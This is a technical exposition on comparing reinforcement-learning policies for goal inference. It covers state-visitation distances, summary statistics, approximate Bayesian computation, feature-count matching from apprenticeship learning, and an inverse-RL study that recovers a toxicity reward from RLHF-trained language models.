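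If an idle footballer's button presses change nothing on the pitch, a distance between states has the advantage of ignoring them, whereas a distance between state-action pairs includes them in full. Fu and colleagues tested both distances in the football simulator. They trained four policies one after another, rewarding each for differing from the earlier ones, and counted the distinct strategies that resulted. Using states alone produced an average of 3.3 strategies in a counter-attack and 2.7 at a corner kick. Adding the actions of all eleven players reduced these counts to 2.3 and 1.0. With only three players, adding actions made no difference. They concluded that with many players, including actions creates misleading diversity, because policies can earn the reward for differing without changing strategy.

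The price of ignoring actions is that a state distance can't separate the agents pushing north and south on slippery ground.

There is also a more general reason to compare visits. A policy's expected total reward depends on the policy only through its state-action distribution:

$$V_\pi=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Two policies with the same distribution therefore get the same score on every reward function of states and actions, including candidates nobody has thought of. When the distributions match only approximately, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* shows that the scores differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a total variation of 0.01 limits the difference to $0.02/(1-\gamma)$. Two agents with the same score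 can still have different distributions, because they can earn it in different states.

### How far a small disagreement can carry an agent

A change in one action affects all the states that come after it. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as a conservation of mass: the weight on a state has to come from episodes that start there or from moves that lead there. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities that policy $\pi$ moves from one state to another, and $d_0$ the distribution of starting states. Then

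$$d_\pi=(1-\gamma)\left(d_0+\gamma P_\pi d_0+\gamma^2P_\pi^2d_0+\dots\right)=(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}d_0$$

Subtracting the target's distribution $d_T$ from the candidate-trained agent's $d_C$ gives, after some algebra,

$$d_C-d_T=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P_C)^{-1}(P_C-P_T)\,d_T$$

This is easiest to read from right to left. Start from the states the target visits, find how differently the two policies would move from there in a single step, and let the agent's own later moves carry that difference onwards. The absolute differences after one step add up to at most twice the average total variation between the actions. The inverse matrix stands for a sum of terms weighted $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$, so it can multiply them by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Since total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, the result is

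$$TV(d_C,d_T)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T}\Big[TV\big(\pi_C(\cdot|s),\pi_T(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* proves the bound in this form, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) contains a similar, earlier one. For state-action pairs, the factor is $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the difference in actions is added to the difference in visited states.

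With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 99, so a disagreement of 0.01 on actions allows a difference of 0.99 between the visited states, almost the maximum. An example from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* reaches this factor. The starting state has two exits, each leading to a state that the agent never leaves. The expert takes the first exit with probability 0.9 and its imitator with probability 0.85. They differ by 0.05 in the starting state, which has a weight of 0.01, so their average disagreement on actions is 0.0005 if they act alike afterwards. The difference between the visited states is 0.0495, which is 99 times as large. If one agent always took the first exit and the other always took the second, the disagreement on actions would be 0.01 and the difference between the visited states would be 0.99.

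Most disagreements between two agents' actions change the states they visit far less than the bound allows. For example, an agent that passes a wall on the opposite side from the target and then rejoins the target's path visits different states for only a few steps. The divergence can be anywhere from zero to the bound, so the action distance alone gives little information about how far apart two agents end up.

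### Five measures and what they need

Total variation, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence apply to visited states as they do to actions, with $p$ as the target's visitation distribution and $q$ as the agent's. All three compare $p$ and $q$ one state at a time, so they ignore how far apart the states are.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two states are. A common choice is $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the states move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. MMD compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

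$$MMD^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $p$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $q$. The averages require only samples.

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats $p$ as a pile of earth and $q$ as a hole of the same volume. It is the least total work, mass times distance, that fills the hole:

$$W(p,q)=\min_{m}\sum_{s,s'}m(s,s')\,c(s,s')$$

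The plan $m(s,s')$ is the amount of mass moved from $s$ to $s'$, and $c$ is the distance between the two states. Finding the best plan is a linear programme over all pairs of states, so a thousand sampled states from each agent make a million pairs. One can instead search for the function whose average differs most between $p$ and $q$, among functions that rise by at most one unit per unit of distance. Neural networks can do this search only approximately, because they cannot represent every such function.

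Suppose the target waits on one square for the whole episode, while three agents wait 1, 5 and 20 squares away. None of them shares a state with the target.

| Measure | What it needs | 1 square away | 5 squares | 20 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Probability of each state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence | The same, with no zeros for the agent where the target goes | infinite | infinite | infinite |
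| Jensen-Shannon | Probability of each state, or a trained classifier | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MMD, width of 1 square | Samples and a kernel | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| MMD, width of 10 squares | Samples and a kernel | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| Wasserstein | Samples and a distance between states | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The first three measures don't show which agent came closest. MMD does, but only up to a separation of a few kernel widths, where it levels off. Wasserstein distance keeps increasing with separation, which helps when all the candidate rewards are poor and the investigator wants to know which to improve.

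Wasserstein needs a relevant measure of the distance between states, however. Two squares on either side of a wall are one unit apart in a straight line but perhaps twenty moves apart, so the number of moves is the better measure. The adjacent crosses are a harder problem, because the agents finish one square apart but have different goals. The Wasserstein distance between them is almost zero, while the total variation distance is almost at its maximum. An investigator who uses Wasserstein should therefore put the objects far apart in the test mazes, or include the colour of the object reached in the state and give it a large weight.

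### Five routes across a grid

Fu and colleagues' five-by-five grid shows where each measure fails. The agent starts in the top left corner and reaches the bottom right in eight moves, each to the right (R) or down (D). Two routes zigzag along the diagonal and a third follows the top and right edges. The routes DRDRRDRD, RDRDDRDR (its mirror image) and RRRRDDDD reproduce the published figures.

The misleading action distances mentioned earlier, 1/2 between the two diagonals and 1/8 between a diagonal and the edge, are the fraction of decisions on which two routes disagree. Each route has eight decisions, so a pair has 16, and a square where the routes diverge counts as two disagreements, one for each route. The diagonals diverge on four squares, which makes 8 disagreements out of 16, and a diagonal and the edge diverge only at the start, which makes 2.

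Fu and colleagues calculated the earth mover's distance using the seven squares between start and finish on each route. The two diagonal routes share three of these squares. Each of the other four moves one square diagonally, a distance of $\sqrt2$, for a total of $4\sqrt2$, or 5.7. Turning a diagonal route into the edge route takes $8\sqrt2$, or 11.3. Dividing these totals by seven gives averages of 0.8 and 1.6 squares.

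Plain total variation between the visited squares also gets this comparison right, but it fails on the other two routes. The fourth stays near the upper boundary without touching the edge route, and the fifth is far from it. Suppose the fourth runs one square inside the edge route (DRRRDDDR) and the fifth follows the left and bottom edges (DDDDRRRR). The table uses Fu and colleagues' published action and earth mover's figures for the first two pairs. The other values are calculated from the routes.

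| Pair of routes | To the eye | Action disagreement | Total variation | MMD, width of 1 square | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two diagonals | close | 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 5.7 |
| Diagonal and top edge | far | 1/8 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 11.3 |
| Top edge and the route just inside it | close | 1/8 | 1 | 0.56 | 9.9 |
| Top edge and the opposite edge | far | 1/8 | 1 | 0.79 | 22.6 |

The edge route shares no square with the fourth or fifth route, so total variation is at its maximum for both pairs. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence also each give the two pairs the same score. Fu and colleagues count MMD among the measures that ignore the distance between states. This criticism seems too harsh, because MMD with a kernel one square wide ranks both comparisons correctly, and one of their own two measures uses the same kind of kernel.

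Separating agents by route can mislead goal inference. All five routes are equally short, so agents trained on a reward given only in the bottom right corner could be 22.6 apart merely because their random seeds differed. Fu and colleagues wanted to find different ways of earning the same reward, and a measure for that purpose should separate the routes. In goal inference, the separation is useful only if one route earns more than another under some candidate reward. Otherwise it is training noise, and the measures that best match human judgement magnify this noise the most.

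### Estimating the distributions from episodes

The investigator must first decide what to record as a state, because the maze in Brown and Young's setup changes every episode. If the record contains only the agent's position, pooled over many random mazes, an agent that seeks red crosses and one that seeks blue crosses will both cover the grid about evenly, and the distance between them will be close to zero. Recording the whole layout means that hardly any state comes up twice, so even two copies of one policy will look completely different when each runs in its own mazes. The investigator can avoid both errors by running both agents in the same mazes and comparing them one maze at a time, or by recording features that carry over between mazes, such as the number of moves to each object.

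The choice of state features can also make a measure misleading. In the football simulator, Fu and colleagues at first measured diversity by how widely the visited states were spread. A set of policies that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 for a set with four distinct passing strategies, because shooting from different positions changed the recorded states a lot and an extra pass between neighbouring players hardly changed them. Irrelevant inputs caused less trouble, as the researchers still found three strategies in the three-player scenario when they fed random noise into a learned version of the Wasserstein distance.

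The simplest way to estimate the distribution of recorded states is a histogram. Kanervisto and colleagues divided each dimension of the state into ten bins, counted visits, and took half the sum of the absolute differences between the two agents' normalised histograms. They avoided KL divergence because so many bins were empty. The number of bins grows tenfold with each dimension, so a walking robot with a 24-dimensional state would need $10^{24}$ bins. On that task the method needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory and could not finish.

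A single Gaussian fitted to the states an agent visits needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, and adding the divergences in both directions makes the measure symmetric. But a single Gaussian is a bad description of an agent that spends half its time in each of two rooms, because the mean lies between the rooms, perhaps inside a wall.

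To cover several clusters, Kanervisto and colleagues borrowed a method from speaker recognition and called the result a policy supervector. They first pool the states of all policies and fit one mixture of $K$ Gaussians to them. For each policy, they then shift the centre of every component towards the policy's own data:

$$\hat\mu_k=\alpha_k\,\bar s_k+(1-\alpha_k)\,\mu_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+16}$$

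Here $\mu_k$ is the shared centre, $\bar s_k$ the average of the policy's states near it, and $n_k$ the number of those states. With 48 states nearby, the centre moves three quarters of the way to the policy's average, but with only 4 it moves one fifth. The shifted centres, joined end to end, form the supervector. The distance between policies $i$ and $j$ is

$$\tfrac12\sum_k w_k\,(\hat\mu_k^i-\hat\mu_k^j)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(\hat\mu_k^i-\hat\mu_k^j)$$

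with the weights $w_k$ and covariances $\Sigma_k$ of the shared mixture. It is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adapted mixtures.

The method moves only the centres, so it can miss how often an agent visits each cluster. Suppose the end squares form two well-separated clusters, one around red crosses and one around blue, with a component on each. If an agent always goes to red, the red centre stays in place because the agent's end squares average out there, and the blue centre stays in place because there is no data to move it. Neither centre moves for an agent that always goes to blue, for the same reasons. The two supervectors are therefore nearly identical, although the agents share no end square. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that one could also adapt the weights and covariances, and adapting the weights seems essential for goal inference.

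The remaining approach is to train a classifier, or discriminator, to tell one policy's states from another's. With equal numbers of states from each, the best possible classifier gives a state the probability $D(s)=p(s)/(p(s)+q(s))$ of coming from the first policy. The investigator can therefore estimate the density ratio $p(s)/q(s)$ as $D(s)/(1-D(s))$ without modelling either density. Imitation learning methods also estimate Jensen-Shannon divergence this way. However, a flexible network may memorise its samples. In a continuous space no two sampled states are identical, so the network can learn to separate even two batches from the same policy. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* shows that a simpler class of discriminators reduces this estimation error, though one that is too simple will miss real differences.

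Kanervisto and colleagues trained one discriminator per policy to distinguish its states from those of all the others, which avoided training one for every pair. Their distance averages the inverse of the density ratio, so a single state whose estimated density is a thousand times lower under the other policy adds a thousand to the sum. This may be one reason the estimator needed so much data.

### A comparison on five control tasks

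Kanervisto and colleagues tested these estimators on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-link arm, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. The states had between 3 and 24 dimensions. On each task they trained three agents with PPO and saved 100 checkpoints of each. They recorded 200 trajectories per checkpoint, drew samples of 100, 50, 25 and 10 trajectories, and repeated the sampling three times. For every sample they computed the distances between all 100 checkpoints of an agent and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

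Two scores measured stability. One was the relative error against the distances that the same method computed from a sample of 100 trajectories, and the other was the variation between the three repetitions. A third score was the correlation between the distances and the differences in average reward, used to check whether the distances reflected anything real.

| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Histogram | Stable and informative, but out of memory on the walking robot |
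| Single Gaussian | Correlated with reward differences, but needed many trajectories to settle |
| Discriminator | Correlated with reward differences, but needed many trajectories to settle |
| Supervector, 64 components | More stable, even with few trajectories |
| Trajectory encoder | Slow to train and performed poorly |

They attribute the stability of supervectors to the shared mixture, which uses data from every policy. The best number of components varied between tasks, and on some, one to four components gave the most stable results.

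However, the error score compares each method with its own results, so it measures stability and cannot detect a method that is consistently wrong. Pulling every policy towards a shared mixture reduces variation between samples whether or not it preserves the important differences between policies. The correlation with reward is some evidence of accuracy, but each agent's checkpoints came from one training run on one reward, so they differed mainly in skill. The experiment included no pair of equally skilled agents with different goals. It supports supervectors as an efficient way to follow training, but gives little reason to prefer them for ranking candidate rewards.

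In a result closer to goal inference, Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert and found that the supervector distance to the expert shrank during training. They also used the method to compare roughly 30,000 policies in one study of training algorithms, a scale that a long list of candidate rewards might require.

More recent work often skips the density model. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* describes a rollout as a "bag of states", with equal mass on each state the agent passed through. Wasserstein distance compares two such bags directly, without binning states or fitting Gaussians. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* searches for a compact set of parameters that reproduces the state visits of many policies. It uses non-parametric estimates because KL divergence is often intractable in continuous spaces.

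### The order of visits

Distances between state distributions ignore the order in which agents visit states. Suppose one agent runs clockwise round a square corridor and another runs anticlockwise, both at the same constant speed. Both spend an equal share of their time on every square, so every distance between their state distributions is zero. Their state-action distributions differ, and so do their distributions over pairs of successive states, which an observer can use when only positions are visible. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) defines a visitation distribution over triplets of state, action and next state, which preserves order over one step. It also notes that sampling recorded triplets is enough to estimate averages over this distribution, so there is no need to construct it explicitly.

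Comparing how often each triplet of state, action and next state occurs can miss longer patterns. An agent with memory might alternate between left and right at a certain fork, while another tosses a coin. In the long run, both take each exit equally often, and their triplets occur at the same rates. This loss matters less for inferring goals when the reward depends only on the present state and action. The total reward then depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs, so the two agents earn the same total under every such reward.

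The loss matters when the goal depends on order, such as fetching a key before going to a door. The usual remedy is to put the relevant history into the state. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) includes a test environment in which a robot should collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal region. The state includes a marker for whether the treasure is still available, so standing in the goal region after collecting the treasure is a different state from standing there without having collected it, and a visitation distance can reflect the difference. But choosing such a marker requires guessing in advance what kind of goal the target might have.

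A distance can also keep time explicitly by comparing two runs step by step. On the five-by-five grid, Fu and colleagues lined up the positions along each pair of routes and took the root of the summed squared gaps. This gave 2.8 for the two diagonals and 4.9 for a diagonal and the edge, the same ranking as the earth mover's distance. Bolychev and colleagues use the largest gap instead:

$$D^T(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{0\le t<T}\|S_t^{1}-S_t^{2}\|\Big]$$

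One measure of divergence is the greatest distance between the two agents' states at any one moment, averaged over many pairs of runs. In each pair, both policies start from the same state and run independently for $T$ steps. A small average guarantees that the states stay close throughout most pairs of runs. For example, if the average is 0.1, the states are ever more than 1 apart in at most 10% of pairs.

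For stochastic policies, though, this distance is not zero between a policy and itself. If the target passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, two of its own runs take different sides half the time. A candidate-trained agent that always goes left also differs from the target half the time, so it can be as close to the target as a perfect copy is. Small delays also increase the distance, because an agent that waits at the start and then follows the target's exact path lags behind it all the way. Their visitation distributions would differ only in the extra time spent on the first square.

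## Summary statistics of whole trajectories

A step-by-step comparison penalises an agent that merely starts late. If we compare only the object each agent reached, the delay makes no difference. The object reached is a summary statistic, meaning a number or short vector computed from whole trajectories. Let $S(x)$ be the statistics of a batch of episodes $x$, with $x_T$ from the target and $x_C$ from a candidate-trained agent. The distance between the two policies is then

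$$D_S(\pi_T,\pi_C)=\lVert S(x_C)-S(x_T)\rVert$$

When $S$ is a single number, the distance is the absolute difference between its two values. $S$ can be an average over episodes (such as the mean length), a measure of spread (such as the standard deviation of the lengths), or the share of episodes that end at each object. All of these require only recorded episodes, but differences that $S$ doesn't capture have no effect on the distance.

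### Sufficiency

A statistic is sufficient if replacing the data $y$ with it loses no information about the reward $\theta$:

$$p(\theta\,|\,S(y))=p(\theta\,|\,y)$$

This holds when the remaining details of the data, given the statistic, are equally probable under every candidate.

Whether a summary statistic is sufficient depends on the test maze and the list of candidate rewards. Suppose a maze contains a red cross ten moves away and a blue cross four moves away, and all agents take the shortest route. Agents trained on "red cross" or "anything red" finish in ten moves, and agents trained on "any cross" finish in four. Episode length is sufficient here because the full trajectory would not separate the first two candidates either. If the blue cross is also ten moves away, episode length carries no information about the goal, but the object reached still does. If a fourth candidate penalises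 open squares, the route also becomes evidence, so neither statistic is sufficient.

Checking sufficiency in general would require the probability of a trajectory given a reward, which nobody can write down. Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, doubt that anyone can find a general method for constructing even approximately sufficient statistics. They divide the error of ABC into the part that comes from replacing the data with the statistics and the part that comes from accepting statistics that are close to the observed ones but not equal to them. Lowering the threshold reduces only the second part. If episode length is the only statistic and both crosses are ten moves away, even a threshold of zero would leave all the candidates as probable as before.

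Kelly and colleagues note that the statistics people use in practice usually lose information. They also warn that insufficient statistics cause problems when people use ABC to compare models. Choosing from a short list of rival goals is much like comparing models.

### Inferring preferences from travel time

Sometimes the investigator cannot choose the statistic, because someone else recorded only a summary. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski give the example of Alice, a commuter who can take any reasonable route to work and prefers some kinds of scenery to others. They ask whether an observer who knows how long her commute takes, but not which way she went, can infer anything about her taste in scenery.

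They assume that Alice follows an optimal policy for her reward $\theta$, and that the observer knows how a path $\xi$ turns into a recorded summary. For $N$ observed summaries $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the exact likelihood is

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\xi}P(y_i|\xi)\,P(\xi|\theta)$$

If Alice's journey took 35 minutes, the sum adds up the probabilities of all the 35-minute routes that someone with her preferences might take.

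The Monte Carlo version avoids listing every route by replacing the sum with $M$ simulated paths $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_M$ from the optimal policy:

$$\hat L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}P(y_i|\xi_n)$$

If a simulated forest lover takes 35 minutes on 120 of 1,000 commutes, the estimated likelihood of a 35-minute commute is 0.12. The observer can therefore simulate paths instead of calculating their probabilities. But if no simulated commute takes exactly 35 minutes, the estimate is zero, which makes the product of the likelihoods for all observed commutes zero. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest adding a small constant, such as $1/M$, to each factor.

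The ABC version also accepts near misses. Its likelihood is the probability that the distance $d_\theta$ between simulated and observed summaries is within the threshold:

$$\tilde L_\varepsilon(\theta)=P(d_\theta\le\varepsilon)$$

They call this "IRL through imitation learning", because the likelihood of a reward now depends on how well its agent imitates the observed behaviour.

To save training runs, they search as in the earlier menu study, with a statistical model of the distances found so far. The model, a Gaussian process, gives each $\theta$ an expected distance $\mu(\theta)$ and a standard deviation $s(\theta)$, which grows far from the rewards already tried. The next reward to try is one where the expected distance is small or the model is very uncertain. After a fixed number of trials, they set the threshold to the lowest expected distance, which they describe as the best the model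 can do. The likelihood is then

$$\tilde L(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\mu(\theta)}{s(\theta)}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\min_\theta\mu(\theta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The best-fitting reward always gets a likelihood of $\Phi(0)=0.5$. If its expected distance is 0.4, another reward with an expected distance of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets $\Phi(-2)$, or about 0.02. If the search has hardly explored the region around that second reward and the standard deviation is 0.4, the likelihood is $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 0.31, so rewards in poorly explored regions aren't ruled out. However, the rule only ranks candidates relative to one another. The best reward would still get 0.5 if its expected distance were 40, so the likelihoods don't show whether any candidate fits well.

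### What path lengths and search times revealed

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski first tested the three likelihoods in grid worlds where they knew the reward. The agent started in a random cell on the edge and walked to a goal in the centre. Two or three kinds of terrain crossed the grid in random strips, and each kind had its own penalty between 0 and −1. The observer saw only the starting cell and the number of steps. The distance was the logarithm of the error in predicted path length.

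In 30 repetitions, the exact, Monte Carlo and ABC methods did not differ significantly in the accuracy of the recovered penalties or in the prediction of new path lengths. All three did better than random guesses. To keep the exact method feasible, the comparison used grids 9 and 11 cells wide and excluded paths longer than 12 steps, which removed 3% and 7% of the observations. The Monte Carlo and ABC approximations also worked on larger grids.

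This is encouraging, because path length seems like poor evidence of an agent's preferences. Varying the starting cells probably helped. A detour from one cell could avoid either of two terrains, but detours from many cells indicate which one the agent avoids. The observed agents also came from the same learning procedure as the simulated ones, so some reward within the search range was certain to reproduce their behaviour. An investigator of an unknown policy may not have this advantage.

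In one example with two terrains, the observations determined the ratio of the terrain penalties but not their scale. If both terrain penalties are already large compared with the penalty for each step, doubling them changes few routes. In other examples, the observations determined both terrain penalties or left both uncertain. A single best estimate would have hidden these differences, which is a good reason to compute the likelihood over the whole range of rewards.

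The second test used the earlier model of people searching an eight-item menu again, in which an agent is penalised for every millisecond it takes. The model had three unknown parameters: how long the eye rests on an item, how long it takes to select one, and the probability of recalling the whole menu after the first look. The distance compared the means and standard deviations of the search times, separately for menus with and without the wanted item. The parameter search tried 1,000 settings and trained an agent on 5 million menu searches for each.

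The model's saccades, or jumps of the eye, were not part of the distance, so they provide an independent check.

| Average per search | Best-fitting model | People | Included in the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, item missing | 430 ms | 470 ms | yes |
| Time, item present | 980 ms | 970 ms | yes |
| Saccades, item missing | 1.4 | 1.9 | no |
| Saccades, item present | 3.1 | 2.2 | no |

The model's search times are within 9% of the human averages, but it makes about a quarter too few saccades when the item is missing and 40% too many when it is present. A model can therefore match human search times while searching differently from people. The posterior also shows the limits of using search times, because longer looks with better recall give about the same times as shorter looks with worse recall. Adding saccade counts to the distance might have separated these combinations, but the counts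 could then no longer have served as a check. Someone inferring a policy's goal could likewise fit the candidates on some statistics and hold back others to check the fit.

### Four statistics in one maze

An investigator who records the episodes can choose the statistics. Suppose a maze contains a red cross ten moves away, a blue cross four moves away and a red circle nine moves away, and the episode ends at the first object reached. The target goes to the red cross in ten moves. Three agents might behave as follows:

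- A clumsy agent trained on "red cross" reaches the red cross in 16 moves.
- An agent trained on "any cross" reaches the blue cross in 4 moves.
- An agent trained on "anything red" reaches the red circle in 9 moves.

The table gives each agent's distance from the target. The return is the total reward, scored here as +1 at the red cross and −0.1 for every other step. The discounted feature count for each object is $\gamma^t$ if the agent reaches it at step $t$ and zero otherwise, with $\gamma=0.99$.

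| Statistic | Clumsy, "red cross" | "Any cross" | "Anything red" | Closest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 6 | 6 | 1 | "anything red" |
| Return | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | "any cross" |
| Object reached | same | different | different | "red cross" |
| Discounted feature counts | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.29 | "red cross" |

Trajectory length depends on the agent's skill and the maze's layout, so differences in length can be misleading about its goal. The return reflects both goal and skill, so an agent that quickly goes to the wrong object can have a return closer to the target's than one that slowly reaches the right object. Calculating the return also requires a known reward, as do the value-weighted action distances. The object reached does not measure skill. Recorded over many mazes, it gives a set of preference frequencies like those Brown and Young collected. Feature counts behave similarly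 but slightly penalise slowness.

The ranking would change if the target's goal depended on the route. If two agents both reach the red cross in ten moves, one along the walls and one across open squares, the distance between them is zero on all four statistics. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to add a count of open squares crossed, which requires already suspecting that open squares matter.

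### What matching feature counts guarantees

Discounted feature counts have a property that the other statistics lack. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a vector of features $\phi(s)$ for each state, with values between 0 and 1, and the expected discounted sum of these features under a policy:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\phi(s)$$

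The second form shows that feature counts are a compressed visitation distribution. With a separate feature for every state, nothing would be lost.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, the expected total reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Suppose the absolute weights add up to at most 1, and the two policies' feature counts are within $\epsilon$ of each other. Then

$$|V_{\pi_T}-V_{\pi_C}|=|w\cdot(\mu(\pi_T)-\mu(\pi_C))|\le\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\pi_T)-\mu(\pi_C)\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

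This holds for every such $w$, so the investigator does not need to know the weights. If the reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

Abbeel and Ng use the distance to choose which reward to try next:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
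3. Stop if that margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise train a new agent on those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

They prove that the loop ends and bound the number of demonstrated trajectories it needs. The bound is very conservative. It comes to about 1.9 million trajectories for 15 features, a discount of 0.99, an allowed error of 1 on counts that can reach 100, and 95% confidence.

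An experiment in a driving simulator needed far less demonstration data. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm qualitatively reproduced all five using 15 features for lanes and distances to other cars. However, the researchers chose each learned policy from 30 iterations by inspection, so the results depended partly on their judgement. Some styles were also matched more closely than others. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned driver 32%.

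Two of these demonstrations show that drivers with different goals can have the same collision count, which was 0.06 in both. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting those in the way. Only the lane features distinguish the first driver, who wants collisions, from the second, who doesn't care about them.

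Adding features helps with such cases, but even a complete match doesn't identify the goal. Abbeel and Ng say that their method need not recover the true reward. The weights in step 2 best separate the expert from the agents found so far. If those agents drift left too often, the next weights will favour the right, whether or not the expert cares about lanes. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the learned "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from its imitators. The weights in the driving study still mostly made sense. The collision weight was 0.108 for the driver who aimed at cars and 0.009 for the driver who ignored them.

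The guarantee also fails for goals that are not weighted sums of the features. Suppose an agent collects two objects per episode, and the features count the red and blue ones. One agent, whose goal is a pair of different colours, always takes one red and one blue, in random order. Another, whose goal is a matching pair, takes two reds in half its episodes and two blues in the other half. If both agents collect objects at the same times, their average discounted counts are identical. But no episode of one has the same counts as any episode of the other, so comparing the distributions of per-episode counts would distinguish them.

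Averaging over agents creates a similar problem. Abbeel and Ng allow a final policy that randomly picks one of several trained policies at the start of each episode, because this mixture can match the expert's counts even when no single policy does. A mixture of an agent that seeks red crosses and one that seeks blue crosses matches a target that goes to each colour equally often, although neither agent has the target's goal. Pooling episodes from several runs on one candidate reward risks the same mistake, so it is safer to compute the statistics for each run first.

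### Language models compared by toxicity

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied a version of Abbeel and Ng's method to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learned from human judgements scores a language model's text. The researchers used a toxicity classifier as the reward model and trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' output.

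The recovered reward was a single linear layer on top of the language model's internal representation of a text. It was fitted to score the RLHF models' non-toxic text above the starting models' toxic text, with a double penalty when the toxic text scored higher. The starting models were then trained again on the recovered reward and compared with the original RLHF models over 15 seeds. In the terms used here, the original RLHF models are the targets and the retrained ones are candidate-trained agents.

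All three statistics in that comparison measure toxicity. One is a toxicity ratio on comments from the Jigsaw dataset, and the others are the mean toxicity and the probability of toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model and statistic | Before RLHF | Original RLHF | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, toxicity ratio | 0.0559 | 0.0419 | 0.0405 |
| 70M, mean toxicity | 0.157 | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| 70M, toxicity probability | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
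| 410M, toxicity ratio | 0.0677 | 0.0608 | 0.0611 |
| 410M, mean toxicity | 0.255 | 0.219 | 0.221 |
| 410M, toxicity probability | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The retrained models are closer to the originals than the starting models are on every row, but not every row is strong evidence. The larger model's mean toxicity fell by 0.036 during RLHF and varied by only about 0.005 between seeds, so the match is informative. Its toxicity probability fell by 1.5 percentage points and varied by 1.2 between seeds, so even the starting model would have looked fairly close to the original.

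A bigger limitation is that two models can have the same toxicity but behave very differently, such as when one answers politely and the other changes the subject. The recovered reward also differed noticeably from the original. For the larger model, the two rewards matched on whether a test sentence was toxic in 72.0% of cases. A failed reward from the 70M experiments, which classified every sentence as non-toxic, still matched the original in 64.2% of cases. One training run also produced 60 reward models, one per pass through the data, and several classified about equally well while giving very different scores. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it offers a range of plausible rewards to choose from.

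The experiment shows that retraining on a recovered reward can reproduce a change in toxicity. It is weaker evidence about the goal as a whole, because the researchers used toxicity both to choose the training examples and to judge the match. Response length or refusal rate could have served as a check, as saccades did in the menu study.

### Scaling and combining statistics

Using several statistics together raises the problem of units. A difference of 6 moves in length would swamp a difference of 0.5 in how often an agent reaches the red cross, although the second is far more important. The usual remedy is to divide each difference by a typical spread $\sigma_j$:

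$$D_S=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{S_j(x_C)-S_j(x_T)}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Fearnhead and Prangle scaled unknowns by their spread in a short pilot run of ABC. In goal inference, it seems better to divide the difference in each statistic by that statistic's spread between agents trained on the same reward with different seeds, so that statistics that depend mostly on the seed have little influence. If the standard deviation between seeds is 8 moves for length and 0.05 for the share of red crosses, a difference of 6 moves becomes 0.75 and a difference of 0.5 in the share becomes 10. Estimating this spread requires several training runs on at least some of the candidate rewards.

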